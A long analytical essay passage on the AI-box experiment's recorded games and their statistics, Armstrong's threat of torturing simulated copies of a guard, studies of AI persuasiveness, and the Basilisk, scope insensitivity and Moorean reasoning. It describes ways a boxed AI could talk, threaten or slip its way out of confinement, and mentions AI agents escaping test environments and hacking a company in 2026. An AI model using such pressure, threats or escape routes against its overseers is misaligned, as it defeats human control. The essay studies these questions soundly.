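The Gatekeeper doesn't lose even if he gives the AI something it could obviously use to escape, such as a limited internet connection. One AI player got access to the medical databases of 500 hospitals, live video from people's phones and permission to release nanobots into the atmosphere, but still lost after two hours and twenty minutes.

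The AI player can decide some of the facts. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say "here it is", and both must treat the cure as real. The AI player also reports the result of any test and can say how the AI was built. These rules stop the gatekeeper from making demands that no human could meet, but he can ignore whatever he hears.

Both players must keep the conversation secret unless they agree otherwise, and they publish only the outcome. Yudkowsky wanted to prevent onlookers from reading the winning argument and saying it would never have worked on them. He wrote most of these rules after his first two games, in which the players had agreed only on secrecy and the two-hour minimum. He says he followed the protocol's rules for the AI in both games anyway.

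### The record

Yudkowsky played Nathan Russell for $10 in March 2002 and David McFadzean for $20 that July, and both released him. McFadzean knew that Russell had lost, but said this proved nothing and that he still couldn't imagine anything that would persuade him.

*Shut up and do the impossible!* reports that Yudkowsky played three more games after people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could get out. He won the first and lost the next two, then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. Gatekeepers who gave in during the first two games missed out on $10 or $20, whereas those who gave in during the later games had to pay him. RationalWiki's *AI-box experiment* quotes Russell Wallace, one of the two gatekeepers who held out, as saying that he took the question of release seriously but "at no point was I on the verge of doing it".

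The other well-documented series was played by a LessWrong user called Tuxedage, who lost a first game as the AI in January 2013. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* then reports two wins: Tuxedage got a gatekeeper called SoundLogic to release the AI, and won another game as the gatekeeper. Tuxedage had also tightened the rules, so that a gatekeeper could no longer browse the web or answer every message with a single letter.

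Demand was so high that Tuxedage doubled the fee for a game from $150 to $300. Two gatekeepers agreed to pay that, or $750 if they lost. One of them, Alexei, held out for two and a half hours and about 13,000 words, under an amended rule that let him decide the facts of the story. The other, who stayed anonymous, held out for five hours and 17,000 words. Tuxedage later beat another anonymous gatekeeper and announced a record of three wins and three losses. That total includes the win as gatekeeper, so Tuxedage won two of five games as the AI.

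Both sides badly misjudged their chances. Alexei had given Tuxedage a 2% chance of winning and the anonymous gatekeeper had given less than 1%, but both said afterwards that they had nearly given in. Tuxedage had estimated a 90% chance of winning one game and an 85% chance of winning the other, and lost both. Alexei concluded that trying and failing to think of a convincing argument is "a terrible method of estimating how likely I am to be persuaded".

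In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, the LessWrong user Datawitch describes losing to a housemate, Ra, who typed from another room. Datawitch had considered it impossible to lose to anyone of roughly equal ability. The two played for no money, and Datawitch let Ra out after about four hours.

The AI Alignment Forum also lists 26 trials by Justin Corwin and a game between MileyCyrus and Dorikka whose log is public.

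### What a handful of games can show

A single genuine release refutes the claim that no determined person would ever give in. As McFadzean pointed out, it doesn't refute the next person's claim that he wouldn't. But McFadzean then lost too, and so did Datawitch, who was just as sure, so such confidence is weak evidence that a person will hold out.

The games are much weaker evidence of how often gatekeepers give in. Assuming that every game has the same chance of release, the table gives the range of chances consistent with each record at the 95% level.

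| AI player | Games as the AI | Releases | Chances of release that fit the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 5 | 3 | 15% to 95% |
| Tuxedage | 5 | 2 | 5% to 85% |
| Both together | 10 | 5 | 19% to 81% |

If Yudkowsky's chance of winning each game were just under 15%, he would still win at least three games in five about one time in forty. If it were just under 95%, he would win three or fewer equally rarely. So his record of three wins in five is compatible with gatekeepers giving in anywhere from seldom to nearly always.

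Even these wide ranges are reliable only if the published games are a fair sample, which is doubtful. At least two commenters on Datawitch's post said they had won as gatekeepers, and one of them wondered how many such wins go unreported because they seem too predictable to mention. If the AI had won only 10 of 200 games, and players wrote up all of those wins but only one in 19 of the other games, the public record would show ten wins for each side. Corwin's 26 trials outnumber those of Yudkowsky and Tuxedage combined, so any overall rate also depends heavily on whether one counts them.

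Another commenter offered to play as gatekeeper and to bet at least $10,000 against $1,000 that no human playing the AI could get out. An AI player with better than one chance in eleven would profit on average, yet the commenter predicted that nobody would accept. If gatekeepers gave in half the time, the offer would be very generous. But people who make such offers may be unusually stubborn, and even a confident player might not want to risk $1,000.

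The players also chose each other. Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who wanted to keep a superintelligence in a box and said they couldn't imagine how it would persuade them. That was a sensible way to test their confidence, but it means his opponents weren't representative of people in general. Tuxedage picked the highest bidders, who were evidently curious about what losing would be like.

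It is hard to tell in which direction the role-play distorts the results. A gatekeeper knows that typing a few words won't release a real AI, so he has much less reason to resist than a real guard. He may even want to lose, if he thinks a defeat would make people take AI more seriously. But he also has less reason to give in. A real guard who believed the AI could cure cancer might release it to save patients, whereas a gatekeeper knows there are no patients and that he wins by saying no.

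Secrecy is also a problem, because a bribed gatekeeper's report would look the same as an honest one. But one reader confirmed that the game with SoundLogic followed the rules, and Alexei checked the log of the anonymous gatekeeper's win. A commenter on Datawitch's post suggested that a trusted person read each log and answer only a few questions, such as whether money had changed hands. Hal Finney had earlier proposed to Yudkowsky that outsiders question the gatekeeper in public before the game, so that everyone could see how firm he was.

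Publishing everything would change how people play, though. Datawitch said things to Ra that were too private for LessWrong, and thought the conversation would have gone differently without the promise of secrecy. A gatekeeper who expects an audience also has an extra reason not to let the AI out.

### Believers, outsiders and the human stand-in

RationalWiki objects that Yudkowsky won against "his own acolytes" and lost to outsiders. On this view, the games show only how convincing his ideas are to people who already share them. His policy for choosing opponents partly supports the objection, since people with a plan for containing a superintelligence must already take the idea of superintelligence seriously.

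But the same article calls his opponents "random people who challenge Yudkowsky", which doesn't fit well with their being his followers. The two losses also came when the gatekeepers had thousands of dollars at stake. Money could explain the difference as well as belief does, and five games are too few to tell which is responsible. I also think the objection matters less than it seems, because the people who guard a real superintelligence will probably take superintelligence seriously, and so will resemble the alleged acolytes more than the outsiders.

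Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that a human is a weak substitute for the AI in the argument, and RationalWiki's article largely agrees. It says that the human player lacks a superintelligence's abilities, that two hours is a short time to win over a determined opponent, and that a real AI would have much longer and need to succeed only once. It also says that consistent success under these conditions would strongly support Yudkowsky's claim. Three wins in five is not consistent success, but it is surprising when the other player can win by repeating the word "no".

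The extra time could matter a great deal. A guard with an independent 1% chance of giving in each day would have about a 97% chance of giving in within a year. At 0.1% a day, the chance would be about 31%. Real days wouldn't be independent, however, because some guards might never give in and others would learn from experience. Tuxedage's anonymous opponent said he would probably have lost if he hadn't read the earlier accounts of the games.

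One commenter on Datawitch's post argued that prisoners and guards play the AI-box game constantly and that prisoners nearly always lose. This is good evidence that ordinary people can rarely talk their way past trained staff, but it is weak evidence about an AI that can outthink the staff, unless greater intelligence doesn't help with persuasion.

RationalWiki suspects that greater intelligence doesn't make a speaker more persuasive. Its article says that people cling to dogmas despite overwhelming arguments, and that a wide gap in intelligence can make persuasion harder, as when an adult tries to convince a two-year-old that she doesn't want a cookie. But the child is hard to persuade because she can't follow the argument, and a more intelligent speaker could choose an argument that the listener can follow.

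### The guard who might be a copy

RationalWiki's list of possible strategies for the AI includes a threat that Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, described in a February 2010 LessWrong post, "The AI in a box boxes you". The AI tells a guard who is about to leave for the evening that unless he releases it, it will create several million conscious copies of him and torture each one for a thousand subjective years. Each copy will begin in the situation the guard was in five minutes ago, live through the same conversation, and be tortured only if it refuses to release the AI. The AI then asks the guard how certain he is that he is outside the box.

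The question is meant to turn a threat against other people into a threat against the guard. A copy would have the same memories and see the same text on the same screen, so the guard can't tell from his experience whether he is the original. If there are five million copies, and he has no reason to think he is one rather than another, his chance of being the original is one in 5,000,001. A copy that refuses will suffer for a thousand years, so a guard who cares only about himself should agree to release the AI. The future tense of the threat doesn't reassure him, because the copies read the same words.

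The AI would need remarkable abilities to carry out this threat. A few minutes of typing contain far too little information to reconstruct a person's brain, so it would need some other source. It might use rough copies, which would also believe they were real, but it would then have to invent a lifetime of memories for each one. And if it could copy the guard accurately, it would not need to threaten anybody, because it could try millions of different speeches on the copies until it found one that worked.

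How much the number of copies matters depends on how the guard reasons. Suppose he gives one chance in a million to the claim that the AI is running copies of him at all. If he settles that question first, and only then asks which person he would be, his chance of being a copy can't exceed one in a million. The AI gains nothing by claiming to have a trillion copies instead of a million. But he might think that he is more likely to be in a world the more people it contains in exactly his position. With a trillion copies, the odds that he is one of them are then

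10^-6 × 10^12 = 1,000,000 to 1,

and the AI can overcome any doubt by naming a larger number, just as Pascal's mugger does. If the guard also cares about what happens to the copies, the AI can raise the stakes in the same way however he reasons about who he is.

As with the Basilisk, the AI gains nothing by carrying out the threat once the guard has refused. If it can predict that he will always respond to a threat by switching it off, it has no reason to threaten him.

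Unlike the Basilisk, this AI already exists and its makers have its code, so it could invite the guard to inspect the code and confirm that it would torture the copies. He should be wary of accepting, because he is better off if the AI can't prove that its threat is genuine. The AI might answer that it has already bound itself to torture the copies of anyone who won't look, but without looking he has no reason to believe that either.

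Armstrong also asked readers to imagine that they know from the AI's design that it is trustworthy, so the guard can't hope it is bluffing. He still has a reason to refuse, because an AI willing to torture millions of people to get its way would be terrible to release. The original guard and his copies think alike, so if they all agree to let it out, it gets out. A guard who cares about the rest of humanity might refuse even if he expected to suffer for it.

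### How persuasive AI has become

None of this tells us whether a real AI would be any good at talking to people. Researchers have since begun to measure that.

In *Import AI 414*, Clark describes *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), a study in which 1,242 Americans took a quiz of trivia and forecasting questions. Some took it alone, while others discussed the questions by text with a human or an AI that tried to persuade them to choose a particular answer. Quiz takers could earn a bonus for accuracy, and human persuaders could earn one for winning people over. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was often more persuasive than the humans, for both right and wrong answers. Its influence shrank as the quiz went on, perhaps because people came to recognise its style.

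Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set AI models against much stronger opponents in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The group, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included ordinary volunteers, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. In three of the experiments, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

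In the first two experiments, the AI models moved opinion by an average of 13.9 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. They beat the elite debaters by 6.0 points, although the debaters had chosen their issues, prepared in advance and competed for £1,000 bonuses. After Hackenburg and colleagues let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at key moments, the gap narrowed to 4.1 points. Canvassers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations trailed the AI by 5.9 points.

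In the last experiment, each person received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children, for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to send about 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people largely could not tell them apart.

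This supports the reply that a human stand-in is weaker than the AI he plays. In Tuxedage's game with Alexei, the two players together produced fewer than 90 words a minute. No person playing the AI could present a gatekeeper with as many arguments in the same time as a current model can. The result also suggests that anyone who keeps an AI in a box could take the easy precaution of making it write slowly and briefly.

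A shift of 14 points is still far less than an AI player needs to win the AI-box experiment. The people in these studies hadn't resolved in advance to resist, and a typical participant became somewhat more favourable to a policy rather than doing something she had sworn never to do. Even the donors risked no more than a pound of money they had just received. However, the models had only a few minutes to inform people, while Yudkowsky's rules allow an AI player to use every kind of manipulation for hours.

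The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted the same people in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared. This is reassuring about elections but not about a guard, who has to give in only once. With a real AI, a later change of mind would come too late. SoundLogic, for example, decided after a fair bit of thought that releasing the AI had been a mistake.

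An AI might escape without persuading anybody. Yudkowsky acknowledges that if security were lax, an AI could escape by persuading a night janitor with a phone, but his rules exclude that possibility. RationalWiki considers security lapses the bigger concern. AI agents escaped from test environments in 2026, which shows that confinement can fail, but not that anyone persuaded a guard.

Datawitch points out that companies don't really try to box their models, and that OpenAI and Google connected theirs to the internet within months of launching them. But as a commenter replied, someone at the company still has to read what a new model writes and decide whether the model is safe to release. The commenter thinks many of these employees consider themselves too sensible to be talked into approving an unsafe one.

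## Why the arguments persuade some people and not others

A gatekeeper can give in to a bad argument and resist a good one. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, false claims persuaded people about as much as true ones. So when one reader loses sleep over the Basilisk and another laughs at it, neither reaction is good evidence about whether the argument is sound. Psychologists and economists have studied some of the causes of these reactions.

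### Why a longer story can seem more likely

A person can find every step of an argument plausible and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion. Suppose an argument has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of being true if the earlier ones are. The chance that all ten are true is 0.9^10, or about 35%. At 80% per step, it is about 11%. Few readers do this multiplication. They accept Roko's argument one step at a time and reach the end feeling that they have accepted the whole.

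Extra steps can even make a story seem more likely. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) gave 142 undergraduates a description of Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it. They called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

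The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, in which case their answer wasn't a mistake. To test this, Tversky and Kahneman had 119 other students rate each statement on a scale from 1 to 9, which gives them no reason to read it that way, and 82% still rated the feminist bank teller as more probable. To see whether the word "probable" was confusing people, they also offered students a bet that didn't use it. They would roll a die with four green faces and two red ones 20 times, and a student would win $25 if the sequence she had picked came up. Most students preferred green-red-green-red-red-red to the same sequence without the first green, although the longer sequence can't come up unless the shorter one does. Of those who played for real money, 65% made this mistake.

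Expertise did not reliably prevent this error. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 physicians to rank the symptoms that a patient with a blood clot in the lung was likely to have. Shortness of breath is typical in such patients, but partial paralysis is very unusual. Across five problems of this kind, an average of 91% of the physicians ranked the typical and unusual symptoms together as more likely than the unusual one alone. Training in statistics helped when the comparison was obvious, and only 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses answered the Linda problem incorrectly. But when the two statements about her were part of a list of eight, doctoral students in decision science did almost as badly as beginners.

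The experiment closest to speculation about AI took place at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982, where most of the 115 participants were professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Tversky and Kahneman think that people notice how likely a suspension would be if there were an invasion, and that this high probability raises their estimate for both events. *Conjunction Fallacy*, a LessWrong post about the experiment, concludes that extra details can make a prediction seem more plausible while making it less probable, and advises readers to count the details in futurists' predictions.

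Adding a motive has the same effect. Students read about a businessman with a smuggling conviction who was under police investigation, and ranked the likelihood of conclusions the police might reach. When one possibility was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it as more likely than his being a drug addict. When the possibility was that he had killed an employee to stop the employee from talking to the police, 50% did, although this excludes killings for any other reason. Roko's argument probably benefits from the same effect. The claim that a future AI will torture people who didn't help it sounds less arbitrary with the added explanation that the prospect of torture would have frightened them into helping, even though this makes the claim narrower.

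Multiplying probabilities can also mislead people. A critic can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough steps, especially if he forgets that one step may make the next more likely or that there are other routes to the same conclusion. Tversky and Kahneman add that people who think in scenarios tend to underrate outcomes that could happen in many ways, each unlikely. The AI in the box can succeed with any one approach, unlike the Basilisk argument, which requires every step to hold. A confident gatekeeper may therefore be making this mistake when he rightly judges that each approach he thinks of would probably fail.

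### Numbers too large to feel

Pascal's Mugging has few steps and relies on how large a number is at stake. People differ in how much such numbers influence them, and most are not influenced much.

The best-known evidence comes from a study that Exxon paid for after its tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989. The company expected the authorities to put a price on the damage with contingent valuation, which asks people in a survey what they would pay for something that has no market price. To test whether such surveys work, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, asked 1,205 shoppers at two malls near Atlanta what their households would pay to put wire nets over ponds of waste oil where migrating waterfowl were dying. Each shopper read one of three questionnaires, which differed only in how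 many birds the nets would save each year. The table gives the results for the 855 usable answers.

| Birds saved each year | Mean offer | Median offer | Mean offer per bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 | 0.04 cents |

When the number of birds was a hundred times larger, the mean offer was only 10% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Desvousges later wrote that this surprised him because he had expected the surveys to pass such a simple test.

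Exxon stood to gain from this result, since it cast doubt on surveys that could have been used against the company. Kevin Boyle, one of the researchers, says that Exxon put no pressure on them. He also points out that each shopper saw only one number, whereas people in a real market can compare options. Surveys that allow comparisons, he says, have found people more responsive to quantity. According to *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, practitioners of contingent valuation readily concede that such surveys can produce results like the one with the birds, but dispute that they usually do. An earlier version of that chapter, *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, counts more than 30 relevant tests with separate groups. The dispute has continued, and in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, Lopes and Kipperberg (2020) got an ambiguous answer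 from their basic analysis of a survey about preventing oil spills of four sizes in Arctic Norway.

Like the shoppers, the mugger's victim hears a single number and has nothing to compare it with. If she feels much the same about 2,000 deaths as about 200,000, she will hardly feel worse about 3^^^^3, so the mugger gains nothing by adding arrows to make the number larger. She weighs many deaths that will almost certainly not happen against her five dollars, and keeps the money. Her feelings have the same effect as the ceiling on value that some theorists recommend, although she has never considered the theory or its drawbacks.

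Pascal's Mugging is therefore most persuasive to people who distrust this feeling. They know that their emotions don't keep up with large numbers, so they correct for this by multiplying the probability by the stakes, and the mugger's argument works only on people who do that. This may be why it bothers people who care a great deal about reasoning well, while others don't find it troubling.

A person who never multiplies the size of an outcome by its probability is safe from the mugger but will make worse mistakes elsewhere. If one relief programme would save 2,000 people and another would save 200,000 for the same money, she may go by feeling and choose the one with the more touching photograph. She may also misjudge small probabilities. One chance in a million and one in 10 quadrillion both sound like "almost none", though the first is ten billion times as large. Someone worried about a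 remote danger may stay just as worried after learning that it is far less likely than she thought.

### People who already believe most of it

The Basilisk depends on several unusual beliefs at once. Suppose an enthusiast thinks four of Roko's premises are each 90% likely, given the earlier ones, and a newcomer thinks each is 10% likely. The enthusiast then puts the chance that all four are true at about 66%, and the newcomer at one in 10,000. They could agree about every inference in Roko's argument and still find each other's reaction absurd.

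The journalist David Auerbach drew a similar conclusion in Slate in 2014. In a passage that LessWrong reproduces, he called it ironic that the Basilisk threatens the mental health only of people who have "already bought into Yudkowsky's thinking". This is partly right, but LessWrong users were more familiar with these ideas than almost anyone, and they generally rejected the argument. People who have studied logical decision theories have usually also come across the case for ignoring blackmail. The people most at risk are probably those who know the premises but not the replies, which would fit Raemon's report that the worried people who contact the moderators are new users.

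The same combination of beliefs puts other people off. LessWrong's account cites Peter Hurford's advice that everyone has a limited supply of "weirdness points". Someone who argues for veganism, anarchism and mind-body dualism together will be taken less seriously on each than if they had argued for only one. On this view, someone who first hears about the risks of AI alongside the Basilisk is likely to dismiss both. The account also gives Ozy Frantz's reply that looking weird attracts an audience open to new ideas. If both are right, a community with many strange ideas will lose sceptical newcomers and keep credulous ones, so the two groups will have less and less chance to correct each other.

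### How the ban made the Basilisk famous

Roko's argument might have been forgotten if Yudkowsky had ignored it. Roko had mentioned that one person at the Singularity Institute was so worried about being punished that they had "terrible nightmares". Yudkowsky quoted this remark in a furious reply, partly in capital letters, and called Roko an idiot. He said he was banning the post to avoid giving people nightmares or giving distant superintelligences a motive for blackmail. He then deleted the post and its comments, and banned the topic on LessWrong for several years.

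A few months later, an anonymous editor added the affair to the article about LessWrong on RationalWiki, a site often critical of the community. The editor described an idea so horrible that Yudkowsky had to censor it for the sake of his readers' sanity, and added, "Yes they really do believe that." RationalWiki remained the main source on the subject for years because users could not discuss it on LessWrong. In 2014 the webcomic xkcd mentioned the Basilisk, and Auerbach's article appeared under the headline "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time".

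LessWrong's ban on discussing Roko's basilisk made the argument more persuasive. It gave readers reason to think that an expert had examined the idea and found it dangerous, and it kept them from looking up the thread and seeing other users dismiss it. Secrecy probably helps the AI-box experiment in the same way. Yudkowsky has never published the logs of his games, so people can imagine that he used a better argument than any they could think of.

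Yudkowsky later wrote on Reddit that he had "very foolishly" yelled at Roko. He said he had been shocked that Roko, believing he had found an idea that would get people tortured, had immediately published it. He had never thought Roko's own version might be right, but he feared that some variant might be, and he saw no benefit to anyone in reading about it. He compared the situation to "BLIT", the 1988 story in which David Langford coined the modern sense of "basilisk". In it, villains spray a mind-erasing image on walls and the good people try to remove it. Yudkowsky's main regret was not making it absolutely clear that yelling at Roko did not mean agreeing with him.

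This account is convenient for him, and his 2010 comment partly contradicts it. He wrote that Roko had done something that "potentially gives superintelligences an increased motive to do extremely evil things", so a reader could fairly conclude that he took the danger seriously. But in the same comment he also doubted that anyone knew enough to be at risk, so he didn't invent his scepticism afterwards.

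If the later account is true, the ban was very weak evidence for the Basilisk. Yudkowsky says that the idea's probability did not affect his decision, because he would have deleted anything of the kind that had no benefit. He would therefore have been almost as likely to delete the idea if it were harmless as if it were dangerous.

Yudkowsky was wrong to think that deleting the post could only do good. The ban spread the idea to far more people than would otherwise have heard of it, including some whom it distressed. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* argues that his conduct was a mistake either way. If he thought someone might repair the argument, he should not have drawn attention to it by scolding Roko in public, and if he didn't, he had no good reason to keep the ban.

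Auerbach described LessWrong's users as "freaked out", and other outlets repeated the claim that the users considered the Basilisk a serious threat. According to LessWrong, the only evidence any of them offered was the moderation. Gwern, a longstanding user, reported that only a few people on the site seemed to take it very seriously. West Coast Stat Views quotes Slate as saying that Roko had given "several" users nightmares and brought them to the point of breakdown, but Roko had mentioned only one person, and Yudkowsky's comment gives no number.

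The evidence on the other side isn't strong either. LessWrong has an interest in its own reputation, and nobody counted how many users believed the argument before the thread disappeared. Still, all the surviving evidence suggests that most people who discussed the Basilisk rejected it and a small number were badly frightened.

### Hell and the wager

Many people recognise the Basilisk at once because they have heard something like it in church. West Coast Stat Views calls it the story of "a vengeful God casting you into hell, nothing more, nothing less". The Conversation compares it with Pascal's wager, since in both an almighty being will punish those who bet against it. RationalWiki also introduced the Basilisk as a futurist version of the wager.

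*Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?* treats the Basilisk as an example of implicit religion, meaning beliefs and habits that look secular but work like religious ones. The paper traces how the Basilisk draws on older religious arguments and links it to the expectation that the Singularity will be a being with its own intentions. The Basilisk arose among people who deride religion and contrast it with the rationality they are trying to perfect, so open atheism evidently doesn't stop a community from returning to religious stories.

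The Basilisk is memorable partly because it resembles a familiar religious story. A listener doesn't need to follow the decision theory to understand a being that sees everything, rewards those who serve it and torments those who knew about it but did nothing. Because she knows the story, she may accept steps in the argument that she would otherwise question. The resemblance can also explain the fear, particularly in people who grew up afraid of hell.

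The Basilisk's likeness to religion doesn't show that the argument is false. Nuclear war resembles the fire at the end of the world in the Book of Revelation, and nuclear weapons are real. A critic who rejects the Basilisk because it sounds religious is judging it by resemblance, much as the students did with Linda. The poor record of prophecies of supernatural punishment is a better reason for doubt, and it supports starting with a low prior. But the critic should also consider that Roko's argument derives the punishment from claims about what engineers might build and how it would reason, which people can examine without any faith. The objections they have found are much better reasons to reject the argument.

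Comparing Roko's Basilisk to Pascal's wager is useful mainly for finding where the argument may be weak. People who know that the wager gives no reason to worship one god rather than another will quickly ask which AI to obey. They still have to check whether the objection carries over, because engineers have some influence over which AI will exist, unlike believers, who can't affect which god exists.

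### The Basilisk as a symbol

The Basilisk has long been better known than the debate it came from. According to The Conversation, the musician Grimes played a character called "Rococo Basilisk" in a 2015 music video. Elon Musk later thought of the same pun, found that she had already used it and wrote to her. The two then became a couple.

By 2026 critics were using the Basilisk against AI research in general. West Coast Stat Views quotes Carl Brown of Internet of Bugs, who links to Roko's post so that readers can see "what kind of crazy underlies all this SuperAI nonsense". Brown grants that some people who fear AI reject every version of the Basilisk, but he thinks it shows what powers they think a superintelligence would have. The blogger goes further and says the whole movement shares this absurdity.

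Doubting that AI could cause human extinction because the Basilisk is ridiculous is guilt by association. The case for that danger needs no premise about torture, copied minds or threats from the future. The affair is some evidence about Yudkowsky's judgement as a moderator, and a reader who believed in the danger only because he does could reasonably become less sure of it. Other evidence, such as surveys of researchers and the behaviour of existing AI systems, doesn't depend on him.

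Albert Burneko applies the Basilisk to the AI industry in *What If We Could Have A Future?* (Defector, 9 September 2026). Two engineers at Anthropic had just written on Twitter that people in the industry earnestly believe AI could kill everyone. Burneko noticed that most people who say this carry on building AI, although one of the two engineers, Jacob Coxon, had quit. He concludes that they want the public to accept AI as inevitable and argue only about how to build it. He sees this as the trick of the Basilisk, an argument that an imagined future is fixed and that people should submit to it before it arrives.

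Burneko is guessing at motives, and some engineers may stay because they think less careful people would replace them. He also dismisses current AI as "Autocorrect", which is hard to reconcile with the agents that hacked into another company that summer. But his complaint about inevitability doesn't depend on either point. The threat in the popular version works only on people who assume that somebody will build the AI regardless of what they do, and if enough of them refused to build it, there would be nothing to fear. Burneko presents this as an answer to the Basilisk, but Roko concluded nearly the same thing in 2010, when he sided with the mob with pitchforks.

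## What an absurd conclusion says about an argument

Roko found his conclusion intolerable and inferred that nobody should build the AI. Most other LessWrong users thought he must have made a mistake because the conclusion was absurd, although they could not agree where the mistake was. Philosophers call their response a Moorean shift, after the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore. Someone who makes this shift accepts that an argument is valid but still rejects its conclusion, and so infers that at least one premise is false.

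If A implies B, a person who is sure of A should believe B, but a person who is sure that B is false should reject A. *One Man's Modus Ponens*, an essay about this reversal, borrows two examples from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. If the square of some fraction were 2, there would be a whole number that is both even and odd, so mathematicians conclude that no such fraction exists. If the square of some number were −1, that number would be neither positive, negative nor zero. This sounds just as strange, but mathematicians accepted it and named the number i. A whole number that is both even and odd would contradict the rest of arithmetic, whereas i only adds to it.

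Few claims about the future are certainly false, so the shift is more useful when stated in probabilities. A valid argument's conclusion is true whenever all its premises are, so it is at least as probable as the premises all being true. A reader who gives Roko's conclusion a probability of 0.1% can therefore give his six premises a joint probability of at most 0.1%.

She can reject the conclusion without finding any single premise absurd. Her doubts about the six premises must add up to at least 99.9%, so she must give at least one of them about a one-in-six chance of being false. She could consider each premise 83% likely if she also thinks that all six are very unlikely to be true together. For example, an AI simple enough for humans to predict might not be powerful enough to recreate the dead.

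The inequality also works in the other direction. Someone who is 90% sure that all the premises are true can't consistently give the conclusion a probability of 0.1%. She has to change one of the two figures, and the inequality doesn't determine which.

### Moore's hands and the charge of begging the question

Moore used the shift against philosophers who denied that anyone can know about a world outside the mind. He held up his hands, said "Here is one hand" and "here is another", and concluded that external things exist. Lycan, in *Moore Against the New Skeptics*, defends him by arguing that a deductive proof is never more than an invitation to compare plausibility. Suppose a philosopher argues that time is unreal, which would mean that Moore did not have breakfast before lunch. Moore remembers having breakfast first today, as he always does, while the philosopher relies on an abstract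 premise about what kind of property "being past" is. Nobody could be surer of that premise than Moore is of his breakfast, so Moore can conclude that one of the philosopher's premises is false without finding out which.

The usual objection is that Moore begs the question, because the sceptic disputes whether he knows such things. Barry Stroud illustrates this with a murder in a country house. An apprentice detective gets a list of everyone in the house from the victim's secretary, eliminates all but the butler, and announces that the butler did it. His master points out that the list may be incomplete. The apprentice can't answer this by saying he knows the butler did it.

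Lycan answers that Moore is only asking which claim is more plausible, and that Stroud never makes the comparison. This is a good reply when the claim is as ordinary as having eaten breakfast, but Stroud's story does show a limit to Moore's method. The apprentice was confident because of the list, so his confidence was no use once his master gave him a reason to distrust the list. A feeling of absurdity is equally useless against an argument that gives good reason to distrust that feeling. The mugger's victim is partly in this position. She feels that his threat can't be worth five dollars, but shoppers offered about the same to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000, which suggests that such feelings barely respond to numbers.

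A second complaint is that Moore is just being stubborn. Kelly considers what a person should conclude when she has searched an argument and found no flaw (*Faits mooréens et révision des croyances, ou le sceptique peut-il gagner ?*, the French translation of his 2005 paper "Moorean Facts and Belief Revision"). The argument may have no flaw, or she may not be well informed or clever enough to find it. If her own limits are the better explanation, she should keep the belief it challenges. Kelly admits that this may still be dogmatism, but an unusually modest kind, because it rests on her doubts about herself. The sceptic also needs people to trust the appearance that his argument is sound, although he normally warns them not to trust appearances.

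Kelly sympathises with Moore, but other philosophers don't think he has refuted the sceptic. Pickavance (2011), in *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)*, argues that Kelly's criticism of scepticism fails. The shift can also protect beliefs that should be given up. *One Man's Modus Ponens* warns that it can become a licence for fanaticism. The paper cites the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, who compares a Christian who believes in the resurrection despite the biological evidence to a defendant who remembers that he is innocent despite the evidence in court.

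Lycan avoids the worst of this by allowing science to correct common sense. The Earth seems flat and motionless, and a granite boulder seems solid, but physicists and astronomers had evidence to the contrary. Moore's certainty withstands only premises that rest on nothing but a philosopher's intuition. The claim that AI will not kill everyone is a forecast, not a memory like Moore's of his breakfast, and evidence about machines can overturn it. The apparent absurdity of a claim about future AI can justify a low prior, but not a refusal to look at the evidence.

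### What a convincing argument is worth

A good argument should raise someone's low prior, but how much depends on how often bad arguments seem good to her. In his Slate Star Codex post *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who wrote an eccentric history of the ancient world. Velikovsky seemed obviously correct to him, then the rebuttals did, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and so on for several more rounds.

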